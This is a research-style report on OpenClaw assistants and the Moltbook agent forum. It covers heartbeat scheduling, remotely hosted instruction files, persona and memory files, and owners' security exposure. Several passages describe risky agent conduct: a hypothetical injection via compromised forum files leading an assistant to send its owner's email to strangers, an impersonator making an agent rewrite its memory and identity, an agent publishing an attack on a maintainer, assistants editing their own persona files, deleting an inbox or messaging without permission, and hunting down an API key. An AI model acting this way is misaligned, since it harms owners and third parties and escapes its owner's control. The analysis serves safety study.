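As of the August release, OpenClaw also no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md when it runs, and owners who have the file must run a repair command, according to the scheduling notes in *v2026.8.1* (2026). The command moves the checklist into the database and turns each valid task into a separate job with the same interval. If an owner updated without running the command, a forum entry in the old file would stop working, and the assistant could stop visiting the forum even though nobody had decided that it should.

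OpenClaw now calls cron jobs "automations" and runs heartbeats on the same scheduler. It recommends an automation for work with its own instructions or schedule, and a heartbeat for general monitoring. The default prompt gives the model the same advice. To visit a forum regularly, an assistant following this advice would create an automation, which its owner can see in a list, inspect and pause, and which is easier to notice than a line in a text file.

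### What 48 wake-ups cost

A heartbeat in the main session sends the model the whole conversation so far. George Zhang, a contributor to the project, added an option on 14 March 2026 that gives each heartbeat a fresh session instead. His note, which appears beside OpenClaw's *Generated Docs Artifacts* (2026), puts the saving at a drop from about 100,000 tokens per heartbeat to between 2,000 and 5,000. For a day of 30-minute heartbeats that gives:

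48 × 100,000 = 4,800,000 tokens with the full conversation

48 × 2,000 = 96,000 tokens, up to 48 × 5,000 = 240,000 tokens, with fresh sessions

The fresh session saves 95 to 98% when the conversation is long. Heartbeats soon after a reset cost much less, so the saving is smaller then. Many model providers also charge less for text they have processed recently. However, the program sends the context to the model again after each tool request. If a heartbeat makes five requests to a forum, the model reads the context six times, so a forum visit costs several times as much as a check that makes no requests.

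Owners have good reason to reduce this token use. An hourly timer lowers the first figure to 2.4 million tokens a day. Setting active hours from 9:00 to 22:00 allows 26 heartbeats a day and lowers it to 2.6 million. Either change reduces visits to a forum, and active hours also leave a gap at night that reflects the owner's settings rather than the assistant's interests.

Owners can also run heartbeats on a cheaper model than the one they chat with. OpenClaw's example is a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), small enough to run on the owner's own computer. It writes much weaker text and follows instructions less reliably than the Claude Opus model in the same page's sample settings. Ines might spend the day talking to Tarn through Opus while Llama wrote Tarn's posts, under the same name and with the same persona file. Forum visitors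 would have no way to tell, so when they judge an owner's assistant by a dull or strange post, they may be judging a different model from the one the owner talks to.

Two of the savings also remove text that could influence a post. A fresh session leaves out the earlier conversation, so Ines's "tell them about the double invoice" would be missing from the context when Tarn next visited Moltbook. A setting called light context leaves out workspace files. In the July version it kept only HEARTBEAT.md, so SOUL.md was dropped. An assistant using both would visit the forum without its persona or the day's chats, and the forum's instructions would make up a much larger share of what it read. Its posts would contain little about its owner unless the model opened the owner's files itself.

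Both settings are off by default. The project's advice on cost shows which savings owners could make, but not how many owners made them.

### One conversation for the owner and the forum

Heartbeats run by default in the same session as the owner's chats, so text can carry over from one to the other. When Tarn reads a feed at 10:30, the posts enter the conversation's history, and they are still in the model's context when Ines asks about a supplier at 11:00. This is often harmless, and a software tip might even help her. But a stranger's claim or request can also affect an answer or action unrelated to the forum, and Ines may not know that the text is there. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* is about this problem, which its full title calls "silent memory pollution".

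In the current version, the gateway also keeps a short record when a heartbeat reports something meaningful but marks it as not worth a message. It gives that record to the model with the owner's next message.

Carry-over in the other direction makes it harder to say who decided on a post. Suppose Ines complains to Tarn at breakfast about late deliveries, without thinking of Moltbook, and Tarn posts about late deliveries at noon. To a visitor, the topic looks self-initiated, and Ines would truthfully say that she never asked for it. Yet without her complaint, Tarn would probably have posted about something else. Her complaint wasn't a nudge in the ordinary sense, because she wasn't trying to influence a post, but it also isn't fair to credit the topic to Tarn alone.

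The forum's text stays in the conversation until the session ends. A session can expire after a day or after a period without messages from the owner, and heartbeats don't extend it. The text then leaves the context unless the assistant has copied it into one of its memory files.

If a heartbeat switches the shared session to a small local model, the session may stay on that model for the owner's next message. OpenClaw's documentation mentions this mainly because the conversation may then be too long for the small model, and it recommends fresh sessions to fix this.

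Hermes Agent's heartbeats allow the same carry-over, but they end differently. Nous Research ties each one to a single conversation, and in a messaging app it ends when the owner resets that conversation or switches to another. OpenClaw's heartbeat belongs to the assistant and continues through every reset until the owner changes the interval or something removes the forum from the checklist.

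## Forum instruction files: how an assistant is signed up and told to return

OpenClaw's timer wakes an assistant but doesn't direct it to any site. For assistants on Moltbook, the request to visit comes from text files that the forum's operators write and keep on their own server. skill.md explains how to join and use the site, heartbeat.md contains the routine for each visit, and rules.md sets limits. In OpenClaw, a skill is a set of written instructions for a task, sometimes with scripts attached.

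### Signing up

On 30 January, two days after the forum opened, its home page gave owners one line to copy, telling their assistant to read skill.md and follow the instructions to join. Below it were three steps, ending with the owner's verification post on X. Willison reproduced the page and parts of skill.md. If Ines, the owner in the invented case, sends the line to her assistant Tarn, the sign-up goes as follows.

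1. Tarn fetches skill.md. The file includes commands that create a folder on Ines's computer and download the forum's files into it.
2. Tarn registers an account with a single API request. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the request needs no login of any kind. Moltbook's server returns the claim link and a key, which Tarn must attach to later requests such as posts.
3. Tarn passes the link to Ines, who publishes a verification post from her own X account. Moltbook later added a second check by email.
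4. Tarn adds an entry about Moltbook to its HEARTBEAT.md, so that later heartbeats can include a visit to the forum.

Ines acts only twice, when she sends the line and when she posts on X. The three steps on the home page did not include the fourth one here, so an owner who read only that page could reasonably think she had just opened an account for her assistant, when she had also set up regular visits. She could have learned this from skill.md, but much of the appeal of the sign-up is that the assistant reads it for her.

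Her message to Tarn was not a standing instruction, because she sent it only once, and it was not an ordinary nudge, because it shaped no particular post. But Tarn would never have visited without it, and its main effect was to let somebody else's standing instruction into Tarn's files. *When Agents Talk* lists HEARTBEAT.md among the files that people write to configure their agents. For an enrolled assistant this is only partly true, because Moltbook's operators wrote the forum entry and the assistant copied it into the file.

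Two different files are named HEARTBEAT.md, and they are easy to confuse. The download commands save the forum's heartbeat.md under that name in the skill's folder, while OpenClaw loads its checklist from the HEARTBEAT.md in the assistant's workspace. An owner who opens the one in the skill's folder sees the forum's routine as it was when the assistant downloaded it. The checklist entry is an instruction to fetch the current version from the server, so the saved copy may be long out of date.

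Owners could also arrange the posting themselves. *Moltbook Field Guide* (AlbionaHoti, 2026) advised them to start with a message dictating the first post, which would give a greeting and state the agent's role. The assistant would then post once a day on a schedule and send the owner a receipt on Telegram. The guide recommended that the assistant only write drafts at first and wait for approval. An assistant set up this way posts at a rate its owner chose, but one person's advice on the forum's fourth day is not evidence of what most owners did.

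### What the claim proves

Claiming a Moltbook account ties it to whoever controls a particular X account. This link seems to be part of what Meta wanted when it bought the forum. In a post quoted in The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents*, Meta's Vishal Shah praised Moltbook as a registry "where agents are verified and tethered to human owners".

*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which analyzes 61 days of Moltbook data, reports that Moltbook does not verify that an agent is behind an account. Researchers therefore cannot tell from its data whether an account is autonomous, directed by a person or operated by hand. Shah's description can still be partly right, because the claim step checks the owner, but a person who registers by hand and writes every post can also complete that step.

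The check on owners is also weak. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles, nearly all of them to one agent each, and concluded that Moltbook had no bot farms. But the typical linked X account had no followers, and 71% had the default picture and no description. Opening an X account is easy, so someone who wanted a hundred agents could open a hundred accounts, and the data would look much the same. The records may also have been incomplete, because 98.8% of owners had a default picture, which is surprisingly high for a group whose profiles often mention founding or building companies.

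Registration doesn't require a person, so a script can create accounts as fast as the server accepts them. This helps explain why so few of the registered agents in Exame's October figures had a verified link to a person.

### From every four hours to every 30 minutes

The entry that Willison copied on 30 January is headed "Moltbook (every 4+ hours)". If that interval has passed, the assistant should fetch heartbeat.md and follow it, then update a timestamp called lastMoltbookCheck in its memory.

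Zerhoudi and colleagues date the change from four hours to 30 minutes to 5 February, using saved versions of the files from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They had 12 versions of heartbeat.md from about five weeks, so the change could have happened a few days earlier.

With OpenClaw's default timer, the change raised the maximum number of visits from six a day to 48. The actual number depends on how the model compares the timestamp with the current time. If Tarn visits during the 10:30 heartbeat and records the time as 10:32, only 28 minutes have passed at 11:00. A model that applies the condition strictly skips that heartbeat and visits at 11:30, which makes 24 visits a day, while one that treats 28 minutes as close enough makes 48. Applying the condition strictly would also lengthen the four-hour interval to four and a half hours.

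Other errors have larger effects. If the model forgets to save the new timestamp, the visit looks due at every heartbeat, even with the four-hour entry. If it saves the timestamp without visiting, that visit is skipped. If the owner has set heartbeats to run in fresh sessions, the timestamp is kept only if the assistant wrote it to a file.

The new interval cannot have reached all assistants at once. An assistant that joined on 30 January had "4+ hours" in a file on its owner's disk, and editing the text on Moltbook's server did not change that copy. The assistant would fetch the new heartbeat.md at its next visit, and the model might then update its own entry or keep the old one. Assistants that joined after 5 February started with the shorter interval. So for some weeks, two accounts with identical software could have visited Moltbook at quite different intervals because their owners had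 signed them up a week apart.

### What the operators ask for at each visit

In February the routine for checking the feed, commenting and posting was an eight-step checklist. Around 1 March the operators replaced it with four steps built around a single address, called home, where the assistant checks its notifications and replies to comments on its own posts. Those replies became the first priority.

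The March version also contains the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while" and an instruction to upvote every post or comment "you genuinely enjoy". The model therefore has to decide whether it has anything to post and which posts count as enjoyable. If Tarn upvotes a post about bicycle chains, the operators are responsible for its voting at all, but the choice of post may be its own.

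Zerhoudi and colleagues note that the operators offer the assistant no payment, token or other practical benefit for taking part. Instead, the instruction file contains social reasons to participate, such as "communities need participation to thrive". It also includes requests to upvote helpful posts, correct wrong ones and welcome newcomers.

A model that follows instructions might visit just as often if the entry contained only the condition and the two actions, without the reasons. Zerhoudi and colleagues think that the numbered steps account for nearly all of the agents' behavior and that agents ignored the general encouragement, but nobody has run the same assistant with and without the reasons.

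Examples in a file can also influence an assistant. In all 41 saved versions of Moltbook's files, every sample command for posting sends the post to the board "general". A model that copies the sample and replaces only the title and text will post there, whatever the subject. An assistant that posts elsewhere, as Tarn did in m/todayilearned, is therefore more likely to have chosen the board itself than one that posts to "general".

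A person has to send the assistant the sign-up link and claim its account, but once the entry is in HEARTBEAT.md, the assistant can visit the forum and post without any further message. It is still following directions from people, but they wrote them in advance and in general terms, and some of them have never met the owner. Some commentators describe more direct control. Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, quotes a magazine article in which Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, a company that builds agents for businesses, says that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* cites a CNBC report that posts seemed to result from human direction of each interaction. Greyling is right about the sign-up, but later visits and posts don't need a new instruction each time.

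### Limits in rules.md

Moltbook's operators added rules.md in early February. It sets rate limits and restricts what new accounts may do. From 8 February, an account in its first 24 hours could make up to three posts and 20 comments and create one board.

A limit like this can work because the model reads it and complies, or because the server refuses requests above it, whether or not the assistant ever fetched the file. Zerhoudi and colleagues treat the first-day caps as hard limits, and new agents' comments did fall steeply. But they also report that new agents made 3.57 posts on average on their first day under the cap, which is impossible if no account could exceed three. Perhaps the server did not hold every newcomer to the cap, or the count starts from an account's first recorded activity, which can come well after registration, when the cap no longer applies.

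The server has a broader limit of about 100 requests a minute for each API user. This hardly restricts an assistant that wakes twice an hour, and matters mainly for scripts and researchers collecting data.

### What remote hosting allows

Enrolled assistants fetch heartbeat.md at each visit, so whoever controls the server can change what they all read without their owners doing anything. Changes to skill.md and rules.md spread more slowly, because an assistant that has already joined sees them only if it fetches those files again. Moltbook's operators changed the instructions often. Zerhoudi and colleagues found six substantive changes in the forum's first five weeks.

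| Date in 2026 | Change | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, with 20 seconds between them | Less commenting |
| 5 February | A visit every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | More visits |
| 8 February | Caps on accounts in their first 24 hours | Less activity by newcomers |
| 14 February | No promotion of cryptocurrency, NFTs or other financial spam in "general" | Less spam |
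| 25 February | A mathematical puzzle before a post becomes visible, and looser advice on following other agents | Fewer posts without a model behind them, more following |
| About 1 March | Shorter routine with replies first and no posting merely because time has passed | Less posting, more replying and voting |

Most of these changes were meant to restrain the assistants, which is the best argument for hosting the routine remotely. If thousands of assistants fill a board with advertisements, the operators can edit one file instead of asking thousands of owners to edit theirs. Daily posts fell by about half after the March redesign, although the researchers had only four days of data from after the change.

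A harmful instruction would reach assistants in the same way. On the day he first described the forum, Willison wrote that people had "better hope" its owner never "rug pulls" (a cryptocurrency term for a fraud in which the people behind a project win others' trust and then take their money) or has the site compromised. An assistant that obeyed such an instruction could do whatever its tools allowed, which might include reading its own user's email and sending it to a stranger. The model could also refuse. Willison thought the latest models were better at refusing malicious instructions, but still a long way from guaranteed safe.

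TechRadar recounts that four days after Moltbook's launch, reporters revealed that a badly configured database had left the site's data open to the public, including 1.5 million agent keys. Moltbook went offline for a time, closed the hole and reset the keys. Anyone with a stolen key could post as that agent but could not instruct it, so this was not quite the danger Willison described. There is no sign that anyone altered heartbeat.md, but operators who left their database open may not have guarded their instruction files much better.

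In May an automated review raised the same concern about the recurring routine. ClawHub is the public directory where OpenClaw users share skills, and its scanner examined a listing for Moltbook on 10 May. ClawHub's *Molt Skills* (2026) describes the skill as mostly in line with its social purpose, but flags three features of the routine:

- It continues over time, whereas an ordinary skill acts when the user calls on it.
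- It gives authority over the assistant's future behaviour to remote text that can change after installation, and that the scanner had not reviewed.
- It lets the assistant post, comment and vote in public without the owner approving each action.

The scanner reads a skill's text without running it, so these findings describe what the routine permits and are not evidence of harm. They are also hardly surprising, since an assistant that needed approval for everything could not participate much in an agent forum. The second feature seems the most serious, because an owner who read every file before joining would still not know what her assistant will read next month.

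### What an owner can do

The forum's control depends on a few lines in HEARTBEAT.md, which the owner can edit. If Ines deletes the Moltbook entry, or asks Tarn to do it, the scheduled visits should stop unless she has also set up a cron job or Tarn has saved the routine somewhere else. The account and its key would remain, so Tarn could still post if she asked. Ines's ability to remove the entry makes the arrangement less drastic than "remote control" suggests, but she may not know the entry exists, because Tarn added it and heartbeats with nothing to report are silent by default.

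Owners also have less drastic options. ClawHub recommends that they review the remote files before use and pin them, which means keeping a fixed copy. Ines could change the entry so that Tarn follows the saved routine in the skill's folder. She would then know exactly what the routine contains, but she would miss improvements such as the March rule against needless posts, and the routine might stop working if Moltbook changed its API.

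ClawHub also advises owners to require approval before each public action. At the time of the scan, however, OpenClaw's heartbeats sent owners nothing by default, so owners would not have seen approval requests unless they had also chosen where to receive them. An owner who required approval without choosing a destination would probably have ended up with an assistant that read the forum but never posted.

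An owner can also keep an agent visiting the forum but replace the forum's routine. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, researchers wrote their own seven-step HEARTBEAT.md, gave it to all their agents and used cron jobs to start a session every 20 minutes. This let them decide what their agents did on Moltbook and how often. The forum's text is influential mainly because it is the default. Replacing it takes some skill and effort, so an owner who joined by pasting one line is unlikely to do it.

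### After Meta's purchase

There is little evidence on whether Meta changed the files after it bought Moltbook on 10 March. The archived versions that Zerhoudi and colleagues compared end on 5 March, so that month's redesign came from the original team. The listing that ClawHub scanned in May still had the 30-minute entry and the request to fetch heartbeat.md. This suggests that the basic method stayed in use after the sale, but a directory listing can be older than the forum's own copy. The listing also doesn't show the current text of heartbeat.md, the file Meta could change most easily and with the widest effect.

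The Decoder reported that, at the time of the purchase, Meta said existing users could continue "temporarily". The forum was still running in October.

Changes in OpenClaw may have affected the method more than the sale did. OpenClaw no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md, so adding the entry to that file doesn't schedule any visits. Under the January wording, the entry could go in HEARTBEAT.md "or equivalent periodic task list", so a capable model might set up a scheduled job instead.

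It is also unclear whether other sites for agents copied the method. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* mentions EvoMap, where agents share strategies, and RentAHuman, where they hire people for physical tasks. Neither is a discussion forum, and a site for hiring people has less need for regular visits. Copying would be easy, since a site needs only a text file at a fixed address and owners willing to send their assistants to it. An assistant enrolled in several such sites would have several outside parties writing parts of its routine, and its owner would pay for every visit.

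<!-- Note to editor, not part of the section: S10–S12 (third-party copies of Moltbook's files) are not used, because the researcher's note leaves their use awaiting your confirmation. This leaves out the topics skill.md suggests and its guidance on when to tell the owner. Schlicht's "30 minutes" remark of 30 January is also left out, because no page supports it. -->

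## Owner files: how persona and memory shape what an assistant posts

When an assistant writes a post, its context includes the forum's routine and files from a folder on the owner's machine, which OpenClaw calls the workspace. The owner can change any of the workspace files in a text editor.

### Which files the model receives, and when

The appendix to *Agents of Chaos* describes the workspace as it was in February 2026, shortly after Moltbook opened.

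| File | Contents | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| BOOTSTRAP.md | A script for the first conversation | Only in a new workspace, until the assistant deletes it |
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and limits | Every turn |
| IDENTITY.md | Name, short self-description, emoji | Every turn |
| USER.md | The owner's name, time zone and preferences | Every turn |
| AGENTS.md | Operating rules, including how to use memory | Every turn |
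| TOOLS.md | Notes about the owner's devices and programs | Every turn |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | Every turn in the owner's private session, never in group chats |
| Daily logs | Running notes, one file per day | When the model opens or searches them |

The files have changed little since. In the current version of OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, the notes on tools have become a part of AGENTS.md.

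OpenClaw keeps MEMORY.md out of group chats, presumably because it holds private facts. But heartbeats run by default in the owner's main session, so MEMORY.md is probably in the context when an assistant posts on Moltbook during a heartbeat, and Moltbook is far more public than a group chat. Whether a private fact then reaches the forum depends on the model.

The gateway doesn't normally load the daily logs, so the model has to open them itself, following an instruction in AGENTS.md. The January version of OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* (2026) requires the assistant to read SOUL.md, USER.md and the last two days' logs at the start of every session, and the instruction ends "Don't ask permission. Just do it." A model can still skip this step. If Tarn, the invented bicycle-shop assistant, noted a double invoice in Monday's log, a post about it on Tuesday depends on Tarn having opened that log.

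The model also writes most of what it will later remember. Before the gateway compresses a conversation that has grown too long, it starts a silent turn in which the model saves whatever it judges worth keeping. Ines, Tarn's owner, doesn't see this turn, but what the model saves can determine which of her remarks Tarn can still use in a post next week.

An assistant can hand part of a job to a sub-agent, a separate run of the model with a smaller context that may not include the persona file. According to an earlier version of OpenClaw's documentation, sub-agents receive only AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md. If Tarn delegated its forum visit to such a sub-agent, the post would appear under Tarn's name, but Tarn's persona file would not have affected the wording.

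### The first conversation

The gateway creates a new owner's files from templates, so the persona file already has content. BOOTSTRAP.md then guides the assistant through a first conversation to settle its identity. Steinberger rewrote these templates on 21 December 2025. In a note on the change, preserved with OpenClaw's *BOOTSTRAP.md* (2025), he said new agents "should boot with spark, not corporate drone energy".

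In an earlier script, OpenClaw's *BOOTSTRAP.md template*, the assistant starts by asking who it is and who the owner is. They then choose the assistant's name, nature ("AI assistant is fine, but maybe you're something weirder"), manner and emoji together. The assistant offers suggestions if the owner is stuck.

The current script divides the work more strictly. The owner chooses the name, and the assistant may not suggest one. The assistant writes one line describing its own manner, which the owner can veto or adjust once, and saves it in SOUL.md. If the owner's first message is a request for real work, the assistant does that before the introductions.

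So the model may have written the only line in a new SOUL.md that is specific to this assistant. If Ines had answered "fine" and left it there, the line would have applied at every later wake-up, and her only contribution to it would have been not objecting.

### The default persona

The rest of the file is the same for every new owner. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Under the first section, Core Truths, the assistant should help without stock phrases such as "Great question!", have opinions, look things up before asking, earn trust by being competent, and remember that it is a guest in somebody's life. Boundaries covers privacy, unfinished messages and group chats. Under Vibe, the assistant should be concise or thorough as needed and neither a "corporate drone" nor a "sycophant". According to the last section, Continuity, the assistant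 wakes up fresh each session and the files are its memory.

Before an owner has typed a word, the template instructs the model to be frank, brief and a little amused, and to disagree when it sees reason to. On a forum, this would produce posts that open with a claim and skip pleasantries. The template doesn't give the assistant a subject to post about, but an assistant that has just read that it is "becoming someone" and wakes without memories can write about that. Memory was the largest of the 98 topic clusters that *When Agents Talk* found among much-discussed Moltbook posts, with 294 of 4,943 posts. The template may have contributed to this, but assistants also have real trouble with lost history and would probably discuss it under any persona.

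OpenClaw's programmers have changed the wording on public actions in the *SOUL.md template*. An older copy includes the rule "When in doubt, ask before acting externally" and a warning to be careful with "anything public". The current one has the assistant check before public actions "nobody asked for". A cautious model had some reason to ask Ines before every Moltbook post under the older text, but it has less reason under the current one because she asked it to join.

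An update doesn't overwrite an existing file, so an assistant normally keeps the template from the day its owner installed it. Two owners who never edited SOUL.md can therefore have assistants with different rules about posting.

### Two invented persona files

The following files, owners and comments are invented. Ines's complete SOUL.md for Tarn reads:

> You help run a bicycle workshop. Write short, dry sentences. Never name a customer. If someone is wrong, tell them, give one reason and stop.

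Marek, a school librarian, has written this one for his assistant, Pip:

> You are warm and easily delighted. Look for the best reading of what others write. You love a big question and like to end on one.

Both assistants use the same model and follow Moltbook's routine. In the feed, both see a post by an agent that has stopped keeping notes about its owner because it considers them a form of spying. Tarn comments: "Wrong. My notes list the wheels that came back twice. Without them we'd true the same wheel a third time." Pip comments: "What a considerate thought! I'd miss my notes on which books the children loved, though. Could our humans read the notes whenever they like?"

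| Feature | Tarn | Pip | How far the persona file settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Dry | Warm | Almost completely |
| Disagreement | Blunt | Softened into a question | Largely, once the model judges that the other agent is wrong |
| Topic | Notes | Notes | Hardly, since the feed supplied it |
| Example used | Wheels | Books | Partly for Tarn, whose file mentions the workshop; Pip's comes from memory or recent chats |
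| Commenting at all | Yes | Yes | Hardly, since the forum's routine asks for it |

An owner can also influence which topics the assistant posts about. If Ines added "Post only about repairs", Tarn would have to skip the argument about notes or steer it towards repairs. Marek's sentence about big questions is less strict, but it might lead Pip to comment on philosophical posts more often than on software tips.

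A persona file can also specify an agent's reactions in advance. For *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, researchers wrote five personas that ranged from uncritical to sceptical. The boldest includes a response to warnings: "Life's too short to play it safe!" If that agent dismissed a forum warning about a risky plan, the dismissal would come almost entirely from whoever wrote the file. Measuring how strongly real posts follow such files requires deployed agents, such as those in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*.

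### Rules that nothing enforces

The instruction "Never name a customer" is only advisory, like the safety reminder in OpenClaw's system prompt. The gateway places the instruction in the context, and the model will usually comply, but no code checks the finished post against the shop's list of customers. For firm limits, the project refers owners to other means, such as restricting which tools the assistant can use, requiring approval for commands, or running it in a sandbox, an isolated area with limited access.

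Notes on tools have the same weakness. If Ines wrote in TOOLS.md that Tarn doesn't use the shop's bank login, Tarn would still have the login.

Two research teams tried to stop their agents from editing their own persona files. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) gave its agents a SOUL.md modelled on OpenClaw's that ended with "Don't modify this file. Read only." *Behavioral Determinants* denied its agents write permission. The written instruction works only as long as the model follows it, whereas without write permission an attempted edit fails whatever the model outputs.

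A rule can also be lost if its file is too long. OpenClaw truncates long files before sending them to the model, at 20,000 characters per file in the current version and 12,000 in an earlier one. Few persona files come near that length, but a MEMORY.md that has grown for months might. A rule near its end could then be missing from the model's context even though the owner still sees it on disk.

### Text the owner never wrote

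The default SOUL.md ends with an invitation for the assistant to rewrite it: "This file is yours to evolve." The assistant is also asked to tell the owner about any change, but this too is only a request. As with HEARTBEAT.md, the assistant can edit this file and its own operating instructions, and whatever it adds has the same standing as text the owner typed.

The appendix to *Agents of Chaos* charts the edits that one agent, Ash, made to its files. A companion web page, *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), covers three agents over 22 days in February and counts 707 edits to text files, 71 of them to MEMORY.md. That averages about eleven edits per agent per day, including about one to long-term memory. Most of these edits may not have changed an instruction, since the total includes essays, daily logs and task lists, and the headline figures don't count edits to SOUL.md separately.

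The page also claims that no researcher prompted some of the essays, but the paper reports that the agents mostly waited for detailed instructions. Even an edit that nobody asked for that day may result from the instruction in AGENTS.md to keep notes, or from the silent turn before compression. The record is good evidence that an assistant's files soon fill with text its owner didn't type, but much weaker evidence that the assistant acts on its own initiative.

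Some of that text came from an attacker. On 11 February, somebody posing as Ash's owner got the agent to rewrite its MEMORY.md twice within ten minutes, and Ash took the name "Amber". The agent got its old name back in a separate recovery session, but the record contains no new version of MEMORY.md from that session.

Owners sometimes ask for a rewrite of their assistant's persona file and leave the wording to others. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* includes a prompt that owners can paste into a chat, telling the assistant to make eight changes to its own file, including stronger opinions, mandatory brevity and permission to swear. The guide supplies the changes, the owner decides to use them and the model writes the sentences.

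This may explain part of the best-known persona file. In February an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python library Matplotlib who had rejected its code. Shambaugh later obtained the agent's SOUL.md from its anonymous operator and published it in a post also available as AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). He considered whether the operator had written the file much as it stood or the agent had gradually edited it to be more combative, and thought the truth was somewhere in between.

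The lines in typical AI style were part of his evidence for self-editing, but several of them closely match OpenClaw's guide. The guide's prompt is in the owner's voice ("If I'm about to do something dumb, say so"), while the file is in the agent's ("If you're about to do something dumb, I'll say so"). Most likely, somebody gave the agent this prompt, or one much like it, and the model rewrote it from its own point of view. The guide is undated, so this is an inference from the wording.

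Two lines that seem most relevant to the attack, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", are in neither the guide nor the default. The operator didn't know when either was added to the file, and mentioned that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. The free-speech line misspells "amendment", a mistake that language models rarely make, so a person probably typed it. The origin of the other line is unknown. *Behavioral Determinants* cites this case as documented personality drift and as its reason for withholding write access. Shambaugh's account is less definite, but the precaution was sensible either way.

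*MicroVerse* (2026) provides some evidence of what models add to their own profiles when they can revise them freely. It placed 25 simulated agents on a grid where they needed water to survive, and each could rewrite a profile of itself. In the pilot data, 27 of the 111 moral limits that agents added concerned self-deception. No owner took part in these changes, so the focus on self-deception probably reflects the model's training and the simulation's prompts. The paper also warns that an agent's description of itself may not match its behaviour.

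### Memory outlasts the persona

An owner who dislikes her assistant's posts may not get the original assistant back by restoring the original SOUL.md if it keeps memories formed under a later version. *Layered Mutability* (2026) tested this by giving a model a self-description that asked for careful, bounded reasoning, then replacing it with one that asked for decisive answers with few caveats. The model built up memories under the second description. When the first description was restored and the memories were kept, the model's answers stayed more decisive than at the start and matched the restored description poorly.

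The experiment was small, and one researcher ran it on a purpose-built program, so the size of the effect may not carry over to OpenClaw. The mechanism should carry over, because MEMORY.md also stays in the context after a change to SOUL.md. If Pip had written "Marek enjoys my long questions" into its memory, deleting the sentence about questions from its persona might change little.

This complicates the test of removing a text and comparing the posts. If all else stays the same, the memories formed under a persona line remain, so the line looks less influential than it was. A fair test of a persona over several weeks would have to start again with an empty memory.

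### Whether such agents are "directed personas"

*When Agents Talk* argues that people determine what their agents believe through these files, and describes the agents as closer to "directed personas" than to independent actors. It allows that the model and the forum may also have an influence, and calls the result delegated agency.

This fits an assistant like Tarn, whose owner wrote the persona file. But the study also counts MEMORY.md, which the assistant normally writes, among the human-written files. The claim is weaker still when assistants edit their own personas, because a file the owner started may contain lines from the model, a guide or a stranger. Flux, an agent at a Northeastern University laboratory, is an extreme case. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* says it was initialized through conversation with Ash instead of by human setup. The agents or their collaborators wrote the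 page's introductions, so this description needs some caution. If it is accurate, Flux's persona had no human author in the usual sense, though people had set up Ash and written the templates.

The view that an owner "determines what it believes" fits least well when the owner keeps the assistant's default persona, which OpenClaw's programmers wrote. In that case, the owner determines the assistant's beliefs only by leaving the file unchanged.

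There seems to be no published count of how many owners customise SOUL.md, and one would be hard to make even with access to the private files. A file can differ from the template without the owner having edited it, because the first conversation adds a line to SOUL.md and the template itself has changed. A researcher would need dated versions of the template and a way to tell the owner's sentences from the model's. Published files are a skewed sample, because owners who share their setup probably take more trouble over it, though some of these files still stay close to the default. claudetools' *SOUL.md* (2026), which one owner prepared in March for a laptop in a network of three assistants, opens with nearly the same text as the template.

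An owner can influence what her assistant posts without editing SOUL.md. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), a study that matched Moltbook agents with their owners' accounts on X, points out that an assistant also accumulates context from the topics its owner raises, the style of her instructions, her comments on drafts and the tasks she gives it. Some of this context enters USER.md and MEMORY.md, so the assistant may post about her work in a style similar to hers.

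## Security scans and audits: what assistants may do and who can reach them

No code enforces the limits in a persona file, so what an assistant can do depends on the access its owner has given it. In OpenClaw's first months, owners often gave their assistants a great deal of access, and from late January 2026 security firms searched the internet for assistants that strangers could reach. This access matters on a forum because the program that reads strangers' posts can also use its owner's accounts, and because anyone who gets into an assistant can post through it.

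### What an owner hands over

An assistant needs the login for each mailbox, calendar or messaging account it handles. Sims, in *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) can manage your entire digital life*, describes assistants with full access to the owner's device, files and logins, and mentions owners who added a credit card. Briefly's *Clawdbot becomes Moltbot, but can't shed security concerns*, which reproduces parts of The Register's report of 27 January, also lists access to encrypted messaging apps, phone numbers and bank accounts.

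OpenClaw can also run shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly, so it can do nearly anything its owner could do at the same keyboard. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, tried this on his own installation at the security firm Bitsight. He asked the assistant for its configuration file, which didn't contain the key to his Anthropic account. When he asked again, the assistant ran a series of commands, searched settings and files, and found the key.

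A sandbox would have limited that search, but *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) found that in the code of 5 March the owner has to switch it on. The paper also found no fixed check on whether a tool request fits what the owner wanted. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* (2026), a code review that mostly defends the project, lists human approval of commands as a default. Cruz doesn't mention approving anything, so the approval step probably didn't cover every command or every installation.

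What an assistant can reach also depends on where the owner installs it. On a personal laptop without a sandbox, it can reach the owner's documents and saved logins. On a spare computer or a rented server, it can reach only what the owner put there, which is why Sims recommends a separate machine. A separate machine doesn't protect connected accounts, though. Ines's assistant Tarn can send email from the shop's mailbox wherever it runs. A rented server also has to be reachable from her phone, and many owners exposed their gateways while setting that up.

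Broad access can cause trouble without any attacker. Krebs on Security (2026) recounts how the OpenClaw assistant of Meta's director of AI safety began mass-deleting her inbox, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a study of users' security reports, quotes an owner whose assistant started sending messages on Discord and Instagram without his permission. Access control failures made up 35.3% of the weaknesses in those reports, but this doesn't show how often assistants overstep, because the reports cover only what people complained about.

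### How a gateway ends up on the open internet

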